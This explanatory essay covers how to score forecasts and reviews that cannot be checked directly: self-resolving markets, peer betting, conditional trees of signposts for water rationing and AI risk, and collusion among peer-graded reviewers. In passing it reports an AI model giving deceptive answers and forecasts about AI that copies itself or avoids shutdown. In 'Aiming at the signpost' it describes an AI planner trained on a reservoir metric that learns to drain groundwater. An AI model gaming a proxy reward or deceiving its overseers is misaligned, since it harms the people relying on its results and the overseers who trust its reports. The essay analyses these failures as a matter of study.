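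With the agency's numbers, the formula for strict honesty requires 12 later reviewers, which rules out a panel of ten. But the formula can require more reviewers than are needed, and in this example one honest later reviewer is enough to make honesty the first reviewer's best choice. After an unfavourable signal, the first reviewer then averages −0.530 for a truthful report and −0.696 for the opposite one.

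Suppose the agency uses k = 12 and wants to score about ten people. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest ending the market with probability 1/(10 + 12) after each report, which gives 22 reviewers on average. Each reviewer then has a 43 per cent chance of getting only the flat fee. Nobody knows in advance who will get only that fee, which matters because a reviewer who was certain of it would have no financial reason to read the plan.

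The lazy equilibrium still exists here, but it is less attractive than under simple agreement payments. If everyone repeats the same number, all reviewers after the first earn zero because they don't improve on the previous report, whereas an honest second reviewer on an honest panel expects to earn 0.100. The first reviewer does better under the lazy equilibrium, earning 0.368 for moving the forecast from 0.5 to a shared 0.9, compared with an average of 0.132 for honest work.

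Rewarding only improvement also limits how much the agency spends. Each reviewer's score cancels against the next one's deduction in the total, so an honest panel that starts at even odds can expect to earn no more than ln 2, or 0.693 points, altogether. But late reviewers earn little because there is little left to learn, so a rate that makes reading the plan worthwhile for the first reviewer may not do so for the tenth. The proofs don't account for the effort reviewing takes, which Srinivasan and colleagues list as a subject for future work.

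Shared evidence is a bigger problem when people report in turn. If all 22 reviewers rely on the same rainfall records, the last one may treat their reports as 22 independent findings and give a confident forecast whether or not the records are right.

### Can a manipulator set the final price?

Peter McCluskey, who had criticized an earlier proposal for such markets in 2008, objects in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) to the simplest version, in which the market price at some moment settles all bets. A trader who wants the plan approved can push the price up. In an ordinary market, other traders would bet against the manipulator because they would profit once the outcome was known. In this version, a trader who corrects the price loses money if the manipulator pushes it back up before the close.

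A random ending prevents the easiest version of this attack, a large trade in the last second. With an ending probability of 1/22, any given report has less than a 5 per cent chance of being the last. But a manipulator doesn't have to report last. Later reviewers believe earlier reports, so falsely reporting a favourable signal, instead of honestly reporting an unfavourable one, multiplies the final odds by 9.3. Later reviewers don't try to correct this because they don't recognise the report as false.

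If the plan is in fact unsound, about four honest reviewers with independent evidence will offset that one lie on average. So a long market with varied evidence can absorb an occasional manipulator. It has much less protection if the vendor has several friends on the panel, or if the honest reviewers all start from the same flawed data and add little of their own. Reviewers who merely suspect manipulation may also stop forecasting the plan's success and start forecasting what the manipulator will do. (Letting holders of a digital token vote on how a market settles raises similar problems.)

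### Laboratory tests

Evidence from real markets can be misleading. Lehmann describes a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75 per cent of the replications correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers settled the bets on the final prices. But the traders had believed they were betting on the replications, so the market's accuracy is not evidence of how people behave when they know that their bets will be settled on the price alone.

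Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, told participants how their market would pay. Six people, four students in Canterbury and two professionals in Melbourne, played ten rounds in which they estimated the proportion of black balls in an urn. Everyone received balls drawn from the urn as evidence. In each round, three people traded in an ordinary market that paid according to the true proportion. The other three traded in a market that closed at a random moment they could not foresee and paid according to its own closing price.

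The two markets' closing prices were within 18 percentage points of each other in nine of the ten rounds. The self-resolving markets had the lower mean squared error, 0.012 against 0.033, but almost all of the difference comes from round nine, when the ordinary market closed at 72 per cent and the true figure was 28 per cent. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams explain the similarity by arguing that the question itself is the only thing all traders can expect one another to notice, so they answer it at face value. One participant said afterwards that they couldn't see what else to base a bet on. The instructions may have helped by describing the closing price as the market's judgment of the probability. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the study was too small to detect differences between the two kinds of market. Nobody was trying to manipulate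 the price, and people betting on an urn have no reputation, client or previous opinion to protect. In *Self-resolving Information Markets* (2020), Ahlstrom-Vij concluded from a second experiment that these markets could be as accurate as ordinary ones.

A simpler kind of market settles on how many people give each answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, pay people who answer "yes" the actual share of "yes" answers minus the share that everyone expected beforehand. People who answer "no" get the reverse. (An earlier draft used the name in its title, *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (2024).)

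On a large panel where everyone expects 55 per cent of reports to be favourable, a reviewer with a favourable signal expects 66.4 per cent and gains 0.114 points by reporting it. A reviewer with an unfavourable signal expects 41.1 per cent and gains 0.139 points. The average gain is 0.125 points, so if the reading costs $60, it is worthwhile when a point pays more than $480. If half the panel skips the reading and guesses, the gain halves and the threshold doubles. If all the answers are the same, the organiser cancels the bets.

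Two experiments tested whether this payment changes behaviour:

- **Effort.** In 2020, 210 American students guessed which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen. They could first see a ball from the chosen box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised the share of tasks in which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying for correct guesses raised it by 23.
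- **Candour.** Later that year, 642 students in the UK said whether they had recently done things that COVID guidance advised against, such as sharing a lift. Peer betting raised admissions by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second. Showing people last week's figures without the bet had no clear effect.

The first result is more convincing because the experimenters could see who had done the work, whereas nobody knows what the students in the second had really done. The increase in the second result appeared when students were asked whether they had done something "at least once", but not when they were asked about "at least twice". It also has another possible explanation. In the first week, the expected share came from a survey without bets, so anyone who guessed that betting would make people more candid could profit by answering "true" regardless of what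 they had done. This explanation is weaker for the second week, when the expected share came from people who had themselves been betting.

The organiser also needs an expected share that everyone accepts, and the agency has none for a one-off plan.

### A panel that meets later

The agency could instead promise that a panel will review the plan in year two, and score this month's forecasts against the panel's verdict. The panel would have two years of reservoir levels, which the last reviewer in a month-long market lacks.

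A panel can also settle questions that have no agreed test. The Forecasting Research Institute has used one for a question about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The answer depends on whether most members of an expert panel agree that it exists. Forecasters therefore have to predict both the technology and how experts will use the term.

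A forecaster predicting a panel's decision should allow for the panel's mistakes. Suppose the panel will approve 90 per cent of sound plans and 40 per cent of unsound ones. A reviewer who gives the plan a 0.3 chance of being sound should put the chance of approval at 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the agency knows both rates, it can recover the reviewer's belief, because (0.55 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.3. If it reads 0.55 as the chance that the plan is sound, it will greatly overestimate the reviewer's confidence in the plan.

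These mistakes also reduce the reward for work. A day's study was worth $90 to a reviewer paid promptly on the outcome, because it moved the reviewer's belief by 0.3. The same study moves the forecast of this panel's verdict by only 0.15. The gain in Brier score depends on the square of the movement, so the study is worth $22.50, or about $15 after two years of discounting and the risk that the agency drops the scheme. That is less than the $25 it was worth to a reviewer who waited six years for the truth. If the panel approved only 10 per cent of unsound plans, the study would be worth about $38, so paying on an early verdict rewards work better than waiting only if the panel is accurate enough.

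A related design settles a long-term market on the result of a separate market for experts. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, who attribute the design to Graefe and Weinhardt, object that an organiser who already knows who the experts are has less need of a market. But the experts may not have time for every question. Suppose the plan rests on 40 claims and a careful evaluator can check only four. The agency can collect forecasts of what the evaluator would conclude about all 40, then have the evaluator check four chosen at random and score the forecasters on those. Multiplying the payments by ten gives forecasters the same incentive as if the evaluator had checked all 40.

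In 2019, Gooen and colleagues explored forecasting a later evaluation as a way to amplify one researcher's work. The four checked claims would give the agency a small sample of how well its forecasters predict the evaluator, but they would not show whether the evaluator is right.

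## Intermediate questions: scoring nearer events that bear on the distant one

An evaluator's verdict in year two is still an opinion about the plan. The agency could instead score its reviewers on *intermediate questions* about events in the meantime, such as how full the reservoirs are next September. The answers are facts, so the agency can use an ordinary proper scoring rule without relying on what other reviewers say.

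### From the distant outcome to a list of signposts

1. The organiser defines the distant outcome precisely. Here it is that the city rations water within six years.
2. Reviewers list nearer events, or *signposts*, that would change their probability of that outcome.
3. For each signpost, reviewers state how likely it is, and how likely the distant outcome would be with it and without it.
4. The organiser keeps the signposts whose answers would tell the agency most.
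5. As each signpost resolves, the organiser scores the forecasts of it.
6. Reviewers replace their forecast of the distant outcome with the conditional forecast that now applies.

Step 4 requires a measure of how informative a signpost is. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of rationing at 0.20 and the chance that the reservoirs fall below half next September at 0.30. If the reservoirs do fall below half, the reviewer would raise the chance of rationing to 0.45. If they don't, the reviewer's forecast must be (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.45)/0.70 = 0.093, because the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each case, have to average 0.20.

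The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so the reviewer starts with a variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Knowing the September level leaves 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.248 in the bad case and 0.093 × 0.907 = 0.084 in the good one, or 0.133 on average. The signpost therefore reduces the variance, which is also the reviewer's expected Brier penalty on the distant question, by about 17 per cent.

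In general, the share removed is s(1 − s)d² / p(1 − p), where s is the probability of the signpost and d is the gap between the two conditional forecasts. A good signpost needs a wide gap and a real chance of going either way:

| Signpost | Its probability | Rationing if yes | Rationing if no | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoirs below half in September | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.093 | 17% |
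| Main dam fails its safety inspection | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.193 | 3% |
| Next summer is hotter than average | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2% |

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure the same thing with the log score. Their *value of information* is how much learning the signpost's answer is expected to improve the log score on the distant question. They divide it by the expected improvement from learning the distant outcome itself. For the reservoirs, the ratio is 0.078/0.500, or 16 per cent, so the two measures give nearly the same result here.

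### What resolves and what does not

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Raj, both give low reservoirs a probability of 0.30. Ana's conditional forecasts of rationing are the ones above, 0.45 if reservoirs are low and 0.093 if they are not. Raj thinks the city could buy water from a neighbour, so his are 0.22 and 0.19. In September the reservoirs fall below half. Both reviewers get the same Brier penalty, 0.49, but Ana's forecast of rationing is now 0.45 and Raj's is 0.22. The agency can't tell from their scores which forecast of rationing to believe.

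The score covers only the forecast of the signpost. The agency can't score the link between the signpost and the distant outcome until year six, and then it can test only the half whose condition occurred, so nobody will observe whether Ana was right about a September with full reservoirs. A reviewer who is paid only for signposts has no reason to think about the links, and someone who forecasts reservoir levels well may still forecast rationing badly.

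Two checks on the links are available sooner, but neither shows that the links are right. The first is whether a reviewer's probabilities are coherent. The probability of low reservoirs and rationing together can't be higher than the probability of rationing alone. McCaslin and colleagues built this check into their survey and found that forecasters often failed it at first. The second is to ask Ana again in October. If she no longer says 0.45, she misjudged how the news would affect her. If she does, she predicted her own opinion correctly, but her theory of rationing could still be badly mistaken.

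### Asking a panel which questions are informative

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest scoring the links against other people's judgment. Teams of forecasters compete to build *conditional trees*, in which each branch is a nearer event and the last branches are the distant outcome. A panel of superforecasters then states the probability of the outcome on every branch. A team does well if its event A has a high *evidence ratio*:

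|mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not-A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

X is the distant outcome, the means are taken across the panel, and the standard deviations measure how much panellists disagree within each branch. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An event therefore scores well if panellists think it matters and agree on how much.

In their example of a good tree, the first event is an AI system scoring above 70 per cent on a test of software engineering by 2030. The probability of very fast economic growth by 2045 is 45 per cent if this happens and 10 per cent if it doesn't. The bad tree starts with the Boston Red Sox winning baseball's World Series, and each later forecast is the same whether or not they win.

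If the agency's panel gave the reservoir forecasts above, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05, the ratio would be 0.357/0.075 = 4.8 (leaving out ε). But the formula doesn't include the probability of the event. With the same standard deviations, the dam inspection would score 9.4, although it removes less than a fifth as much variance. Karger and colleagues do tell teams to avoid unlikely events. They prefer asking about a naval skirmish in the South China Sea to asking about a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would be far more alarming but is far less likely. The formula can also give high scores to trivial questions on which the panel agrees. A gap of 0.01 on which the panel agrees to within 0.001 would score 10, unless ε is large enough to lower the score. The value of information has neither problem, so it seems the better measure for choosing questions.

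A second team predicts the forecasts on each tree under reciprocal scoring. This rewards forecasters promptly for thinking about how the questions are linked, but a question still gets an excellent rating if both teams make the same mistake about what it implies. Karger and colleagues propose practising on games such as Battleship, where a computer can work out the best question, but they acknowledge that real forecasting has no such benchmark.

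### Conditional trees for AI risk

McCaslin and colleagues tried a version of this between May 2022 and October 2023, without the reciprocal scoring. The distant outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10 per cent chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the outcome's probability. The researchers turned these into 75 questions and used one-minute forecasts to pick the most promising. Eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered a random selection.

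The table gives the average share of each group's uncertainty that some of the questions would resolve, on the log measure:

| Event and deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill over a million people and the response does little to prevent a repeat (2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut off many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
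| Developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten extinction will be feasible and cheap (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, safety looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and, by several tests, aligned with human intentions (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |

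The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from two public forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). It is not surprising that the interview questions did better, because forecasting sites don't choose their questions for this purpose. For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

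Much of the value in the table comes from single opinions. One superforecaster gave the second event a 0.5 per cent chance, but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Measured by the log score, the question would resolve 25 per cent of that person's uncertainty, compared with an average of about 0.5 per cent for the other seven. On the variance measure, the same person's answers give only 5 per cent, because the log score penalises tiny probabilities much more heavily.

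The ratings were also unstable. The researchers asked colleagues who knew the experts well to guess which questions the experts would find informative, and the guesses were poor. A question drawn at random from the bottom half of the first screening came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, before any question in the survey had reached its deadline, two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. Most of the questions were expected to change the group's estimate by less than that.

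### A disagreement that nearer events barely touch

Nearer events could also help people who disagree about a distant outcome find out who is right. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The participants disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 in the concerned group were all experts, and the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about that risk.

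The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The groups remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5 per cent.

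Such a question is hard to find because no signpost can be expected to narrow the gap between two opponents' forecasts unless they disagree about how likely it is. As in a self-resolving market, people who reason consistently don't expect new evidence to move their forecasts on average. If the two agree on how likely the signpost is, neither expects the gap to change on average, however much each would update. This assumes that the more worried person stays the more worried one whether or not the signpost happens.

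Suppose a worried forecaster puts the catastrophe at 25 per cent and gives a signpost a 60 per cent chance of happening. Her estimate would rise to 35 per cent if the signpost happened and fall to 10 per cent if it didn't. A sceptic puts the catastrophe at 1 per cent and gives the signpost a 10 per cent chance, with estimates of 5 and 0.6 per cent. If the signpost's real chance is 29 per cent, their forecasts after it resolves will average about 17 and 2 per cent, so the gap between them will shrink on average from 24 points to about 15. One of them has made a surprising forecast about the signpost and will probably have to move towards the other's estimate of the catastrophe.

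The participants mostly disagreed about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their estimates for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. Scoring both groups in 2030 may show which understands AI in the 2020s better, but it will settle little of their disagreement.

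Both groups also found the question of whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030 highly informative. That question resolves on time, but its answer depends on other people's opinions.

### What has resolved so far

Most of the collaboration's questions have 2030 deadlines, as do the earliest questions in McCaslin and colleagues' main ratings. Their full list has one question for 2026 and four for 2027. The 2026 question requires at least two of three things: review articles written entirely by AI, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey, which someone would have to run, in which mechanical engineers say that they couldn't do their current research without AI.

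One intermediate question has probably resolved "yes" before its deadline. It concerns deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and it resolves "yes" if a leading laboratory publicly reports that its own system behaved deceptively. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that a monitor had flagged a small share of its o1 model's answers as deceptive. If that counts, the experts' average forecast of 66 per cent was better than the superforecasters' 32 per cent. The superforecasters also said that a "yes" would, on average, roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk, so researchers could now ask them whether it has.

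The links between the signposts and the extinction question take much longer to score. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on a forecasting site, pairs four of the signposts with that question and ends in July 2100.

### Writing the questions automatically

McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and they suggest that language models could make the process cheaper. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions automatically. AI agents with web access drafted up to seven questions from each of 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts, and added precise rules for resolving them. Other agents kept only the questions they judged excellent, unambiguous and almost certain to be resolvable by an agent.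 After duplicates were removed, 1,499 of the 14,073 drafts remained, nearly all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

In January 2026 a second set of agents looked up the answers. An expert forecaster checked 100 of them by hand:

- Three questions had no valid answer, because the data they depended on was unavailable. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate a rate of about 4 per cent, with a range from 1 to 8. The human-written questions on Metaculus have historically had a rate of about 8 per cent.
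- The agents resolved four questions wrongly. In two cases they gave the wrong answer, and in the other two they gave an answer where there was none. The estimated error rate is 5 per cent, with a range from 2 to 10.

The builders ran these tests themselves, and a separate check gave less favourable results. Outside forecasters rated 149 questions and accepted about three quarters, judging 17 per cent trivial or uninteresting and 8 per cent flawed.

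An agency that needs hundreds of signposts could tolerate these error rates. The harder problem is that the filtering doesn't test whether a question bears on a distant outcome. A question about next month's fentanyl seizures can be clear without helping anyone forecast the next decade.

One experiment comes closer to testing these links. For each of 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had an agent write three to five subquestions meant to help answer it. A model researched and forecast the subquestions before forecasting the main question. The final forecasts had an average Brier penalty of 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions. This is weak evidence that the links between subquestions and main questions were good, because the improvement appeared in 94.4 per cent of random resamples, just short of the usual standard, and the forecasts with subquestions also rested on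 more research, some of it done two days later. But because the main questions resolved within weeks, researchers could use the same set-up to test the links directly, by checking whether the answers to subquestions shift forecasts in the right direction.

### When a signpost carries only part of the effect

A signpost can predict rationing without causing it, which can make the link between them hard to interpret. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the trees project pointed out an example. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems first cause serious but limited harm, known as a warning shot. The reader agreed that a warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but objected that it might also frighten governments into acting, which would reduce the risk. A conditional forecast combines both effects in one number.

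The distinction matters more when the agency wants to judge the *plan* by its early results. It then needs what statisticians call the surrogate condition, which requires that the decision affect the final outcome only through the intermediate result. Once you know the reservoir level in year two, knowing which plan the city followed must not help you predict whether it will ration water. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang use this condition to estimate long-term effects from short-term data.

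The condition fails in the following case. In past records, cities whose reservoirs were at least 80 per cent full in year two went on to ration water 10 per cent of the time, and other cities 40 per cent of the time. Under the existing policy, the agency has an even chance of reaching that level, so its risk of rationing is 25 per cent. The new plan raises the chance to 90 per cent, which would cut the risk to 13 per cent if the past rates still applied. But the plan keeps the reservoirs full by pumping groundwater. Cities that do this go on to ration 35 per cent of the time even if their reservoirs reach 80 per cent in year two, and 60 per cent of the time if they don't. The plan's true risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 37.5 per cent, up from 25 per cent under the existing policy.

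For example, in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart-attack patients but increased the number of deaths.

Several intermediate results can together satisfy the condition when none does alone. If the agency also measured the water table, it would see the harm from the pumping. This is a stronger reason for using several signposts than the one Karger and colleagues give, which is that a group is less noisy than a single signpost. But the agency has to know what to measure, and it can check the condition only against past cases whose final results are known. An unusual plan may have no such cases.

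### Aiming at the signpost

The link between an intermediate event and the distant one may also weaken when people or AI systems try to bring about the intermediate event. The agency estimated its links from cities that weren't being paid for their reservoir levels in year two. Suppose it now trains an AI planner by rewarding it for that level. Plans that save water reach 80 per cent nine times in ten, while plans that drain the groundwater reach it 99 times in 100. Training will favour draining, which leaves the city nearly three times as likely to ration water. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the planner's reward never depended on the groundwater.

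A forecaster who can influence a signpost has the simpler option of making the prediction come true. A reviewer who works for the water utility could predict full reservoirs with certainty, then delay a scheduled release of water until October and earn a perfect score. In other cases, the organization a question is about controls the evidence. The question about deceptive AI can resolve "yes" because a laboratory publishes a finding, so a laboratory that wanted a "no" could choose not to publish it. The question about power-seeking AI resolves "yes" only if developers try to disable the system at a cost of more than $5 million, so a company that kept the system running would prevent the warning sign from appearing.

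People who propose or rate the questions can also cheat. McCaslin and colleagues offered interviewees $1,000 for a question later rated among the most valuable. Anyone rating their own question could raise its value by claiming that the answer would change their mind completely, and no one could disprove this for decades. In the study, other people did the final rating, which is a sensible precaution.

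The agency can make the signposts harder to game by having someone independent measure them and by including some, such as the water table, that would reveal the likely side effects of cheating. It could also draw up a long list and choose at random which ones to score after the planner has submitted its plan. A planner that doesn't know which ten of 60 measurements will count has to do reasonably well on all of them. It could still exploit whatever isn't on the list, and an AI system that searches through thousands of plans is more likely than a human planner to find a way to do that.

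## Collusion, copying and how to limit them

A planner that finds a gap in a list of measurements is gaming its score alone. Judges who are scored against one another can also do it together, sometimes without meaning to. On the water agency's panel, four different things could make reports agree for reasons unrelated to the plan:

- Three reviewers who know each other agree in advance what to say.
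- Reviewers who never speak settle on the same easy answer, because each expects the others to choose it.
- One reviewer sees a colleague's report and copies it.
- Several reviewers each ask the same language model for a verdict instead of reading the plan.

Keeping reviewers apart can prevent them from making a deal, and sealing their reports until all are in stops them from copying each other. But reviewers can still all choose an answer that everyone can guess, or consult the same chatbot.

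### A shared coin pays better than the truth

Multi-task scores subtract the agreement that occurs across different plans, so a panel that always says "favourable" earns nothing. But reviewers can still gain by sharing one coin flip per plan and all saying "favourable" for heads and "unfavourable" for tails. They then always agree on the same plan and agree half the time on different plans. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, four times the 0.125 that honest reviewers earn, and the correlated agreement mechanism pays the same. Under Kong's determinant payment with four plans, the coin earns 0.25 on average, 16 times the 1/64 that honesty earns.

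The proofs behind these payments are still correct, but they assume that the judges have no information except the signal. The coin is another signal, and it predicts a colleague's report better than the plan does.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that judges could replace a coin flip with a feature of the item's description, for example by saying "favourable" whenever a plan's title has an even number of letters. Students who grade one another's essays may do something similar with less planning, because they can all see an essay's length and formatting at a glance.

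Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that no payment based only on reports can rule this out unless the organiser knows how the judges' signals are distributed. If a rule pays more for one pattern of signals than for another, a glance will in some cases produce the better-paid pattern and careful reading the worse-paid one. Judges will then earn more by reporting what they see at a glance. Even if both patterns pay the same, judges will prefer the glance because it takes no effort. The organiser sees only the reports and can't tell which signal they came from.

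### How many people it takes

If two reviewers know that the agency will compare them with each other, they can base their reports on the same coin flip and earn 0.5 each. Random pairing makes this harder. Suppose that three of the ten reviewers share a coin, the other seven are honest, and the agency compares each reviewer with a random colleague. A member of the ring is paired with another member with probability 2/9 and earns 0.5. Against an honest reviewer, the member earns nothing on average, because the coin is unrelated to the plan. The member's expected payment is therefore 0.5 × 2/9 = 0.111. Turning honest would reduce it to 0.125 × 7/9 = 0.097, so no member gains by doing so alone.

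A ring of two is unstable because each member earns 0.056 but would earn 0.111 by reporting honestly. With these signals, a stable ring on a panel of n reviewers needs more than (n + 4)/5 members, so at least three out of ten or 21 out of 100.

Once a ring is stable, other reviewers have an incentive to join it. An honest reviewer outside the ring of three earns 0.083, but would earn 0.167 as its fourth member.

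These figures ignore the cost of reading. Suppose a point is worth $800 and reading a plan means giving up $60 of other work. An honest reviewer on an honest panel earns $100 a plan, or $40 after subtracting that cost, while members of a ring of three earn $89 each and read nothing. Even a ring of two is now stable, because each member earns $44 and would net only $29 by reviewing honestly. The agency would have to offer more than $1,080 a point to break up pairs by payment alone.

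The more reassuring results about collusion usually show that people outside a ring still have a reason to be honest, not that its members have a reason to leave. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves that correlated agreement stays truthful when up to half the population is hostile, provided the honest half is accurate enough. In our example, the worst that hostile reviewers can do to an honest one is report the opposite of what they see. The honest reviewer then loses 0.125 with each hostile colleague and gains 0.125 with each honest one, so honest reporting is worthwhile as long as the hostile colleagues are a minority.

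### Anchor questions

Reviewers who all answer by the same coin flip will match each other, but they won't reliably match the facts. The agency can use this by adding *anchor questions*, which look like the others but have answers that are already known or soon will be. For example, it could mix in plans that other cities adopted years ago, with the names and dates removed. Reviewers who can't spot the anchors have to treat every plan as a possible anchor.

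The agency's reviewers get the right signal 75 per cent of the time, and a coin flip is right half the time. Suppose a share p of the reports are on anchors, where a correct answer earns 1 point, and the rest earn the usual peer payment. A ring member who starts reporting honestly gains 0.25 points on average on each anchor.

In the ring of three, a member who turns honest loses 0.111 − 0.097 = 0.014 on each unchecked report. Honesty therefore earns a higher expected score if 0.25p exceeds 0.014(1 − p), so the agency needs to check only about 5 per cent of reports. If all ten reviewers share the coin, a member who turns honest has no honest colleague to agree with and loses 0.5 on each unchecked report. The condition becomes 0.25p > 0.5(1 − p), and the agency has to check 67 per cent.

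The alternative is to award more points for a correct anchor. If a correct anchor earns S points and the agency checks a share p of the reports, S has to exceed 2(1 − p)/p to break the ring of ten. This threshold is 18 points when the agency checks a tenth of the reports and 38 when it checks a twentieth. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper on a cryptocurrency network, suggests a similar rule. If tests occur with probability p, penalties proportional to 1/p leave a coalition with nothing to gain from dishonest work.

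High stakes can deprive honest reviewers of a lot of money, because they get a quarter of the anchors wrong. At $800 a point, a reviewer who got a single 38-point anchor wrong would miss out on $30,400. The anchors also have to resemble the real question. If reviewers can recognise an old plan, or look up what happened to the city, they can read the anchors carefully and flip the coin for everything else.

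### Whether to keep the peer payments

An agency that is going to check some reports anyway could pay a flat fee for the others. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that this works better than combining checks with peer payments. With reading costs of $60, or 0.075 points, a reviewer on a flat fee reads if 0.25p is more than 0.075, so the agency has to check 30 per cent of reports. What the other reviewers do makes no difference. With peer payments on the unchecked reports, it makes a large one:

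| Reviewers sharing a coin | Share to check with peer payments | Share to check with a flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% |
| Two | 10% | 30% |
| Three | 34% | 30% |
| Five | 57% | 30% |
| All ten | 77% | 30% |

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this result for the peer payments they knew of that need no prior and work on small panels, including correlated agreement and Witkowski and Parkes's version of the truth serum. Under mild conditions, making the honest equilibrium the best one for everybody takes at least as much checking as making honesty each judge's best choice under a flat fee. Peer payments reward a judge for going along with the group, so when the group is lazy, the checks have to overcome that reward as well as the effort of reading. They had already used checks with a flat reward to run peer grading in a large class, and report that it worked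 well over three years.

The theorem is about the worst equilibrium, but the top rows of the table show that if nearly all the reviewers would be honest anyway, peer payments can make the reading worthwhile with few or no checks. The choice depends on how likely the agency thinks a ring is, and it usually has little evidence about that.

Another way to limit collusion is to use a few checks to support many peer comparisons. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teaching staff check the top layer, and each lower layer is scored on how well it agrees with the layer above. The top students have a reason to be honest whatever anyone else does, which gives each layer below a reason to be honest too, so honesty is the only equilibrium. However, students have to know which layer they are in, and those at the top face different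 rules from the rest.

In *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that earlier comparisons of peer payments and spot-checking contradicted one another partly because researchers had used different measures of success. They propose rating a peer payment by the amount of spot-checking that would work equally well. An agency could then ask whether a peer payment works as well as checking, say, 20 per cent of answers to its own kind of question.

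The agency's bigger difficulty is getting trusted answers. Unlike a teacher with a stack of essays, it has to rely either on old plans, which test whether reviewers are careful in general, or on a trusted evaluator, who may make the same mistake as the reviewers.

### What people did when agreement paid

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested how people respond to peer payments in a game on Mechanical Turk. Players were in groups of three or four. Each player received a candy from one of two kinds of house and told a clown which candy it was. The odds were the same as for our reviewers' signals, with gummy bears as the favourable signal. The game lasted 20 or 30 rounds, and players couldn't talk to each other but could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

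The first two payment rules rewarded players for matching a random peer. The next two came from *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) and were designed to discourage collusion. They compared each player's report with everyone else's and paid little when all the reports were the same.

| Payment rule | What happened by the end |
|---|---|
| Matching pays, most of all on M&M's | 46% of games had settled on everyone saying "M&M's", and 5% on the truth |
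| Matching pays equally on either candy | 36% had settled on "gummy bears", and under 4% on the truth |
| Identical reports are not an equilibrium | Under 5% had settled on a three-to-one split, and none on the truth |
| Identical reports pay $0.15, honesty about $0.50 | Under 2% had settled on identical reports, and none on the truth |
| Flat $0.90 a round, playing alone | Two thirds of players told the truth in every round |

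In the second version, neither candy paid more, and players still settled on the same answer without speaking. Gummy bears were slightly more common overall, at 55 per cent, and players said afterwards that they had chosen them for that reason. This is good evidence that keeping judges apart doesn't prevent coordination.

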